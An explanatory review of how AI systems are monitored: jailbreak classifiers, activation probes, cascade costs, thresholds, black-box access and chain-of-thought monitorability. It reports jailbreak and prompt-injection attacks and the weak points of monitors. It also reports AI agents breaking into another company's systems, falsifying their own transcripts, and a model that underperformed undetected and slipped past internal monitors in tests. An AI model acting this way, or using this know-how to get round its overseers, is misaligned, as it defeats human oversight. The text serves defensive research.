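| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Version 5 drove more safely by itself, but the car as a whole became more dangerous. The further training had mostly eliminated crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, so the monitor could not prevent a larger share of those that remained. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the car with version 5 and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes as with version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

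Terrosi and colleagues offer these results as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Without the monitor, even version 5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in light traffic, so it was far from a finished product. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of time steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten steps a second. These false alarms could not cause a crash in the simulation, but they might on a real road.

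The researchers conclude that a company has to test the model and the monitor together whenever it changes the model. Monitors that read activations need more work because retraining changes the activations, so engineers have to record new patterns, distances or boxes before testing. In the York process, they would have to measure the new model's accuracy on every degraded set and update the risk labels to match.

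As a detector improves, its remaining errors are more likely to involve situations that are also rare in test data. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of an overturned lorry and of people in winter clothes seen by a detector trained on summer images. Researchers cannot produce such scenes by adding blur or haze to ordinary photographs. The runway collection includes footage from real landings, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained their network only on synthetic images.

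## How small a monitor can be: experiments on language models

Engineers who monitor a car's camera have to look for signs of errors they cannot describe in advance. A company that runs a chat assistant can describe some of the harms it wants to prevent, such as help with making a chemical weapon, and train a guard model on examples of them. But the guard model has to process everything users and the assistant write, so its size largely determines the overhead.

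### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models that Anthropic built to keep its assistant from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic already trained the assistant to refuse such requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get an answer anyway. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly all questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

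The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the assistant may and may not write about. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote questions and answers for every entry, and the researchers trained two guard models on these. One guard model reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the assistant writes it and updates its estimate of harm with every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

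Anthropic tested two versions. The first was a prototype that used a guard model as large as the assistant. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use.

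The second version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and covered only chemical weapons. It added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the assistant. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the assistant alone, but the paid testers never attacked it. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic, so a guard model's refusal rate depends partly on which harms it covers.

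Simply shrinking the guard model makes it less accurate. Sharma and colleagues trained guard models of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more jailbreak attempts at the same false alarm rate. The larger ones also did better on attempts unlike those in their training data.

During the prototype's trial, a fault in the surrounding software made it look as if one tester had found a universal jailbreak. The guard model had flagged the answers correctly, but the system still sent up to 128 more tokens to the user. At 50 tokens a second, that is about two and a half seconds of unchecked text.

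### Four systems compared

A year later, Anthropic published a redesign that needs far less computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems, all of which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- **Two separate guard models.** This is the earlier design, with one guard model for messages and a smaller one for answers.
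- **One guard model for the whole exchange.** Some harmful answers look innocent unless the monitor also sees the question, so a single guard model reads both. It is larger than the old answer checker and costs more to run.
- **A cascade of two guard models.** A small guard model reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard model about three times its size.
- **A probe followed by a guard model.** A probe, which reads the assistant's activations, replaces the small guard model.

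The table gives the cost of each system relative to the first. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate guard models | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| One guard model for the exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.0089 |
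| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then guard model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.0051 |

If the first system adds 23.7 per cent to the assistant's computation, as the 2025 version did, the last system adds about 0.8 per cent. This is consistent with the roughly 1 per cent that Srikumar and Nguyen report.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, a sevenfold reduction. But their own version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. The final system also refuses more than either of the two systems immediately before it. It would refuse 500 in a million exchanges, while the cascade of guard models would refuse 360.

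The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker still, because the testers found so few. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade of guard models, testers making 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the conditions between trials, replacing four of the eight target questions, changing the rewards and using the systems to guard different assistants.

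None of the paid testers found a jailbreak that got past the cascade of guard models and produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What a cascade costs

The average cost of a two-stage cascade per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second and e the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on, or escalates. In Anthropic's cascade of guard models, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of this, or 77 per cent, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

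By this formula, the cascade should cut compute by a factor of 2.3 compared with running the second stage on everything. The researchers report a total reduction by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single guard model, but a newer model and more efficient software account for a factor of 3. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the formula gives with these rounded figures.

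A cascade cannot cost less to run than its first stage. Even if Anthropic's small guard model had escalated nothing, the system would have cost a third as much as running the large model on everything. Making the second stage cheaper would hardly have helped, so the researchers had to find a much cheaper first stage.

A cascade can also cost more to run than its second stage alone. This happens, for example, when the first stage costs a third as much as the second and escalates more than two-thirds of the traffic. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which uses a cascade to estimate how uncertain a language model is, extends the formula to any number of stages. Each stage adds its cost multiplied by the share of cases that reach it.

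The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. If the first stage catches 98 per cent of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 90 per cent of those, the cascade catches 88 per cent. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted that one in ten ordinary exchanges would go to the second stage.

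*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) shows both effects in an experiment on contract review. It tests monitors that look for instructions planted in contracts to mislead an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-sized model, screened every contract, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked those it flagged. Haiku alone wrongly flagged 80 per cent of a control set in which the text addressed to a machine was harmless. The recheck reduced this to zero and added only 0.02 cents per contract, so the two models together matched Opus's precision at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus throughout. However, they missed the one attack in ten that Haiku had not flagged.

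### A monitor that is one weighted sum

While an assistant writes an answer, it computes activations for every token. A guard model ignores these and processes the same text again from the beginning. A linear probe uses the activations that the assistant has already computed. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

z = w · x + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

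Here x is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A score z of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, a score of −4 to about 2 per cent and a score of 4 to about 98 per cent.

A probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the computation required with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on every layer would then need 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A small guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. Even if Gemma had twice as many activations, the guard model would still need more than 10,000 times as many operations.

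Theorists have proved limits on filters that have much less computing power than the model they protect. These limits may matter less for a probe, because it starts from the larger model's activations. However, the operator needs access to those activations and has to train a new probe for each new assistant.

A plain probe reacts too readily to single tokens. If every token in a harmless answer scored −4 except one that scored 6, the probe would estimate a 99.8 per cent probability of harm at that token and stop the answer. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over the last 16 tokens. In this example, the average is −3.4, or a probability of about 3 per cent. Smoothing also delays real alarms. If the scores change from −4 to 4 when an answer becomes harmful, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. In operation, the system uses a running average that gives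 recent tokens more weight, because it then needs to store only one number.

The second change addresses a problem with the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges rather than individual tokens. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that paragraph a low score in the harmful exchange and a high score in the harmless one, which pushes the score towards 50 per cent. The researchers instead weight each token's error in proportion to e raised to the power of its smoothed score, so a token that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can therefore give the opening of a harmful answer a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score later. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm dominates the training error.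 This suits how operators use the probe, since one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information. They set every monitor's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of a set of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 per cent of the attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe did not flag. The probe did better than the small guard model from the cascade and almost as well as the large one. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

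The test used a fixed set of recorded attempts whose writers were not trying to evade this probe, so it does not measure how the probe would perform against people who were. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the guard models did, and setting a threshold on everyday conversation would not reveal this difference.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. The decision on each escalated exchange is based on a weighted average of the probe's score (55 per cent) and the guard model's score (45 per cent). This works better than combining two guard models, because a probe and a guard model make less similar mistakes than two guard models do. The second monitor in the cascade is therefore less likely to repeat the first one's errors.

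When Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the guard model. Out of a million exchanges, the guard model would check 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. Because harmful exchanges are rare, most of those refusals would probably be mistakes, but users might well tolerate one wrong refusal in 2,000 exchanges.

### Probes for Gemini

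Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reported the results in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). This harm is hard to define narrowly, because a request to find a weakness in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner. The probes read only what the user sends, so they can block a request before the model answers it, but they cannot check the answer. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

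The researchers trained the probes on just over 3,000 examples, nearly all of them short. They chose each probe's threshold on a separate validation set and tested it on a third set. No prompt appears in more than one set. The ordinary messages for training came from one Google product. Those for validation came from another and had nothing to do with programming, while those for testing were all about programming. Very long inputs, known jailbreaks and attacks that a language model had reworded appeared only in the test set. This test is much stricter than the one Vardal and colleagues gave their road-sign monitor, because hazy versions of the same photograph could appear in both their training and test data.

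Kramár and colleagues compare monitors by a single figure that weights three kinds of error: 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary message, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security. The published totals match these weights if one first averages the error rates within each kind. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers also tested as a guard model, the three averages are 0.5, 11.5 and 16.9 per cent. Its weighted error is (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9) / 57, or only 2.04 per cent, even though its average miss rate is 11.5 per cent.

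The next table compares three language models with four probes. The selected probe is the one that the researchers chose for further experiments.

| Monitor | Weighted error | False alarms, ordinary long inputs | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.06% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.42% | 33.9% |
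| Probe trained on long inputs | 2.38% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.34% | 35.5% |
| Variant of the selected probe | 2.50% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.73% | 23.0% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.03% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.41% | 41.8% |
| Simple averaged probe | 6.18% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.13% | 47.6% |

Kramár and colleagues report lower errors for Flash and Pro than for the variant of the selected probe, although they write that the variant outperforms all the language models. It does beat Flash Lite, the smallest of the three. The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. In an earlier version of the analysis, that weight was 1 instead of 5, and two probes ranked ahead of both Flash and Pro.

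The selected probe missed the same share of short attacks as Flash and half as many long ones. But it missed about twice as many reworded attacks, and about twice as many attacks that developed over several messages (26 per cent against 14). The probe still misses many attacks, but this is a very good result given that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

The researchers also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows messages that score below the lower threshold on the probe, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the language model. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, every high-scoring message gets a second check. Google's arrangement saves that computation, but if the probe scores a harmless message above the upper threshold, no later stage can correct the error.

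The best combination of the probe and Flash had a lower error than either alone and passed about 8 per cent of messages to Flash. By the cascade formula, it needs about a twelfth of the computation of running Flash on every message, because the probe uses almost none. An appendix gives the share passed on as about 3 per cent, which would reduce the computation further. Another combination had a lower error than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the computation. But the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers plotted these combinations using the test data, which makes the best of them look slightly better than it would on new messages.

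### Why long inputs defeat a simple probe

The simple averaged probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones. The long inputs in this test are about a million tokens, nearly all program code, with a short harmful request somewhere among them. The probe scores every token and takes the average. If 100 harmful tokens score 8 and 899,900 harmless ones score −2, the average is −1.999, which is too close to the −2 it would be without the harmful tokens for any usable threshold to separate the two.

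Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long inputs, because the probe has many more chances to be wrong. If each of 900,000 positions had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 59 per cent of harmless inputs would raise at least one. One probe that relied on the highest scores missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long inputs.

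The selected probe lies between these extremes. A small neural network first transforms the activations at each token. The probe then computes an average over every run of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and takes the highest average. A short harmful passage can dominate a run of ten tokens, but a single odd token is less likely to. This design reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 3.03 per cent, with false alarms on 1.2 per cent of ordinary long inputs, although the probe was trained only on short examples.

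Training on long inputs also reduced the miss rate, to 1.34 per cent, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit into the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. A probe that takes hardly any computation to run can still be expensive to develop.

A much larger monitor can also miss long attacks. Flash Lite, a complete language model that needs thousands of times as much computation as a probe, missed 55 per cent of the long attacks.

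### Thresholds, unlisted harms and persistent attackers

Both companies tested their own monitors and had plenty of ordinary traffic for setting thresholds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), by Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, examines what happens with less data. Gao tested probes on AI agents that read text containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Just after an agent had read such a text, a probe used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would obey.

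At a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, even though its AUROC was high, at 0.922. This can happen if, for example, 8 out of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case and the other 92 score lower than all the harmful ones. The AUROC is then 0.92, but to keep false alarms to five, the operator has to set the threshold above at least three of those eight harmless cases, and therefore above every harmful one.

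A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, because an agent may retry a task and a reviewer would have to deal with it if any attempt raised an alarm. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, 40 per cent of harmless cases will raise at least one. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms, raised them in 19 and 20 per cent of cases.

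Gao considers 38 cases too few to judge the probe and does not conclude that probes fail in general. On two other datasets, monitors that used both activations and text caught 64 and 72 per cent of the target cases at thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent. The study also shows that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 per cent confident that false alarms stay below 5 per cent. For Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, the same formula gives about 6,000. A company with millions of users can easily collect that many, but a small firm with a new agent may not be able to.

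Other results on prompt injection are more encouraging. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), probes detected whether an agent had read planted instructions, with an AUROC between 0.956 and 1.000 even against attacks adapted to the defence, so the signal is evidently present in the activations. But these figures, like Gao's 0.922, measure how well the probes rank cases, not the share of attacks an operator would catch at a tolerable false alarm rate.

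A monitor may also fail because its list of harms is incomplete. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 arrangements of monitors that read text but not activations. On prompt injection, monitors that judged whether the content of a conversation was harmful had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. An injected instruction to send a payment is harmful because the user never asked for it, not because of its content. The guard models in the test had no category for prompt injection, and making them larger would not have added one. Anthropic's classifiers have the same limitation by design, since they learn from a list of forbidden content.

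Even when a harm is on the list, determined attackers can look for the monitor's weak points. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. In one experiment, they had a language model reword harmful requests, and counted an attempt as a success only if it got past the monitor and Gemini then gave a harmful answer. After they improved the attacking model's instructions, 26 per cent of single attempts succeeded.

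The attacking model did better when it started afresh each time than when it learned from its failures. If each attempt had an independent 26 per cent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 95 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some requests are much harder to get through than others. A monitor that checks each message separately gives an attacker a new chance with every message. An operator can limit those chances by counting flagged messages per account and suspending accounts with too many. Even a monitor that misses a quarter of attempts would flag most people who keep trying, although somebody with many accounts could spread the attempts among them.

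## What is lost without access to a model's internals

Anthropic and Google can attach probes to Claude and Gemini, but a hospital that rents one of these models over the internet can't do so at any price. The hospital's monitor can use only what the provider sends back, which may leave out the best evidence of an error.

### Who can read what

| | Messages and answers | Token probabilities | Reasoning text | Activations |
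|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer using an interface | Its own | If the provider returns them | In full, as a summary or not at all | No |
| Outside evaluator | Yes | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Anyone running open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI has access to its own models' internals, and its internal monitors read activations, reasoning text and agents' use of tools, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site.

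A customer's options depend on what the model's interface returns. Suppose the hospital asks a rented model whether a patient's message describes an emergency, and the model computes a 60 per cent probability for "Yes". The hospital can set a threshold on that probability if the interface returns it. If the interface returns only the answer, the hospital would have to ask the same question about 90 times to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

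Summaries of reasoning can also omit decisions that a customer's monitor needs to detect. For example, an agent might decide in its reasoning to skip a safety test, while the summary records only that it prepared the software for release.

Outside evaluators get only the access that the developer agrees to give. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reports that voluntary audits of leading closed models had mostly involved black-box access, meaning evaluators could only send inputs and look at outputs. Companies have since promised more access. Anthropic says that "embedded evaluators" inside the company will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (October 2026). But nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. Anthropic will pay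 the first of these evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, which is already its business partner.

Even evaluators who work on a company's premises may not get to use the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either.

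### Asking a model or reading its activations

To find out what activations add, researchers can give monitors different access to the same cases. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, did this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o. Their main comparison includes these methods:

- **Asking the model.** GPT-4o reads a text and then a question, such as whether the text contains violence. The score is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No".
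- **A plain probe.** GPT-4o reads the text without a question, and a linear probe reads the activations at the last token.
- **A prompted probe.** GPT-4o reads the text and the question, but the probe reads its activations instead of its answer.

The researchers tested these on harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews and GPT-4o's own factual errors. For the errors, they used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o answer each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This gave them about 10,000 question-answer pairs, half of them correct. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

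Probes trained on few labelled examples found it hard to outperform asking the model, but all the kinds of probe could do better with enough examples. The difference was largest for factual errors, where every probe was substantially better than asking GPT-4o whether the answer was correct. The activations therefore contained information about errors that was missing from GPT-4o's replies.

Tillman and Mossing think their results probably underestimate what asking the model can achieve, because they tried few wordings and did not let the model reason before it replied. They also mention that a much smaller text classifier, trained on a larger dataset, matched or slightly outperformed their best methods at detecting harassment and violence. A customer who wants to detect those harms may lose very little by having only the text.

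A prompted probe also takes more computation than a plain one, because the model must process the conversation again with the question. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens and ten questions of 20 tokens each, putting each question both before and after the text requires processing more than 10,000 tokens. Tillman and Mossing put the question only at the end, so the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for every question. This works almost as well and reduces the total to about 1,200 tokens.

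Asking carries another risk if the model has learned to deceive. A monitor that shares its weights with the monitored model might hide that model's misbehaviour, and the question could trigger it to do so. A plain probe avoids the trigger because it adds no text and does not run the model again.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with separate language models that read only the text. Both kinds of monitor had to recognise conversations in which a poor answer could do significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes read one of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained the probes on texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health.

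The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the computation. But at a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor should be used alone if false alarms directly affect users.

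The probe's mistakes suggest it relied partly on particular words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also failed on a message that recommended "responsible money laundering".

These experiments test whether Llama's activations reveal something about a text, whoever wrote it. An outsider could copy a closed model's conversations into Llama and apply the same probe. This would lose the saving in computation, because Llama would have to process every conversation just for the check, but it would not necessarily reduce accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether any dangerous state is detectable only from a model's internals. Detecting a model's own factual errors is more likely to require access to its internals, since another model's activations may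 not show which facts GPT-4o has learned.

The results of the two studies seem to conflict on whether combining monitors helps. Tillman and Mossing gained almost nothing by adding GPT-4o's answer to a probe on GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe by averaging its score with that of a text monitor, even one weaker than the probe. Monitors built on the same model may make similar mistakes, which could explain the difference. Adding McKenzie and colleagues' probe to a text monitor that used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, also did not improve on that text monitor's best result.

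McKenzie and colleagues saved computation by sending only the conversations closest to the probe's median score to the text monitor. One text monitor, with 8 billion parameters, achieved the same AUROC when it checked only 40 per cent of conversations. This rule suits their test data, half of which were high-stakes, because the median falls between the two groups. If only one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, the median would fall among the ordinary ones, and the text monitor would mostly recheck those. An operator would then have to recheck conversations around a higher score.

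### Comparing several answers

A customer who can see only a model's text output can look for errors by asking the same question several times. The model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, but its answers may vary when it is guessing. A monitor using this method shows the user one answer and raises an alarm if the others disagree with it.

Getting five answers to compare costs five times as much as getting one if the customer pays for the question each time. The multiple is lower if the provider processes the question once and reuses the result. Suppose the question and its background documents come to 2,000 tokens, each answer is 200 tokens, and a token costs five times as much to write as to read. One answer then costs as much as reading 2,000 + 5 × 200 = 3,000 tokens, and five cost as much as reading 2,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 7,000, or 2.3 times as much. The provider can write the answers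 in parallel, but the user still has to wait for the slowest one and for the comparison.

Comparing dates or numbers takes almost no computation. Explanations can express the same thing in different words, so the customer needs another language model to judge whether they agree. Checking the displayed answer against the other four takes four comparisons, and checking every pair among the five takes ten.

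The next table shows how such a monitor would perform on two invented questions. The model answers each question five times independently, each time giving either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. The stricter rule raises an alarm if any of the four extra answers differs from the displayed answer. The more lenient rule raises an alarm only if at most one of the four matches the displayed answer.

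| Chance that the model answers correctly | Displayed answer | Flagged by the stricter rule | Flagged by the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right | 76% | 8% |
| 70% | Wrong | 99% | 65% |
| 5% | Right | almost 100% | 99% |
| 5% | Wrong | 19% | almost 0% |

The lenient rule works quite well on the first question. On the second, the model nearly always makes the same mistake, so the rule flags the rare correct answers and lets nearly all the wrong ones through. More attempts would not help, because disagreement is a stand-in for error and measures only how consistent the model is.

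Activations might reveal some of these consistent errors, but the SimpleQA experiment does not show whether they do. Tillman and Mossing used the five answers only to select questions and did not test how well disagreement among the answers would predict errors. GPT-4o may have given five different wrong answers to some questions, and a customer could have noticed that disagreement without a probe.

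Comparing answers also does little against misuse. Someone who has found a reliable jailbreak may get the same dangerous instructions five times. A customer can ask an agent for five proposals for its next step and compare them before the agent carries one out, but if the agent has misunderstood its task, all five may contain the same mistake.

### Reasoning text and how much it reveals

Reasoning text can show why an agent chose an action, which the action alone may not. If an agent deletes a test from a program, a monitor that sees only the deletion can't easily tell whether the test was out of date or the agent was trying to hide a failure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls the ability to monitor reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle.

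Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that changes to training or model architecture could remove the opportunity to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. To help developers notice this loss, they propose having a language model score reasoning text on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer).

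Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408". Its reasoning is legible and covers every step. If it wrote only "multiply, then check", the words would still be legible, but coverage would be poor because the calculation is missing. Several leading models scored highly on both legibility and coverage when Emmons and colleagues tested them on difficult problems.

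High scores do not show that the text describes how the model reached its answer. A model could write a complete and readable justification for a decision it made for another reason. Emmons and colleagues therefore recommend their measure as a complement to tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that in tests of that kind the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

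A "full-context" monitor, which reads the agent's actions and their results together with its reasoning, does not fully make up for this loss. According to OpenAI's more detailed report on the model, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, full-context monitorability was also significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

More reassuringly, the overview also reports that OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These include some harmful actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong address, but a monitor can detect many of these from the action itself.

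OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if the monitor relies partly on reasoning text, Astra could receive fewer flags either because it behaves better or because it reveals less. To tell which, OpenAI would need evidence that doesn't depend on what Astra writes about itself. The overview concludes that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their reasoning.

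Changes in architecture could reduce monitorability further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can process the same activations repeatedly before writing the next token. This lets a model do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They fear that if other companies extend the technique, models' reasoning could eventually become completely unreadable to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called on the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning.

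An agent may also tamper with the record. The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed that a scoring program would read them. METR, as quoted by Henry, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. An operator can make tampering harder by having a separate system record each step as it happens, where the agent can't reach it. This protects the record from later changes, but the reasoning it records may still be dishonest.

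### What open weights allow

Anyone with enough hardware can read the activations and full reasoning of an open-weight model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. Its reasoning is always switched on. In multi-turn conversations, the user's software must also keep the earlier reasoning and send it back to the model, according to documentation cited by the research firm SemiAnalysis. A monitor can therefore read the reasoning at every turn.

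Hardware is the main barrier to using Kimi K3's open weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, puts their size at 1.5 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 19 processors. The report says the model is accessible mainly to organisations that already run large models.

Reading the activations of such a model also takes special software. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the internals of neural networks, reports difficulties with an earlier version, Kimi K2. The software that runs the model keeps the processors busy by merging tokens from many users' requests into one long list and splitting long inputs into parts. It also divides the model across eight processors, each holding a slice of the weights. A monitor has to reassemble the activations and track which conversation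 and token each one belongs to. A mistake might cause it to raise an alarm about the wrong user.

Goodfire also promotes probes as a way to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of this behaviour and probes that can detect it in real time and at scale. The company has a commercial interest in the claim. It also discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with OpenAI in 2026, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

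The title claims more than a successful probe can establish. A probe can separate cheating from honest work without the model "knowing" anything. For example, if cheating is more common on one kind of task, the probe may have learned to recognise that task. McKenzie and colleagues' probe similarly reacted to the word "emergency". The most useful test for a buyer would compare the probe with a text monitor on the same new tasks, at the same false alarm rate, and count the cheating each one misses.

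### From audits to continuous checks

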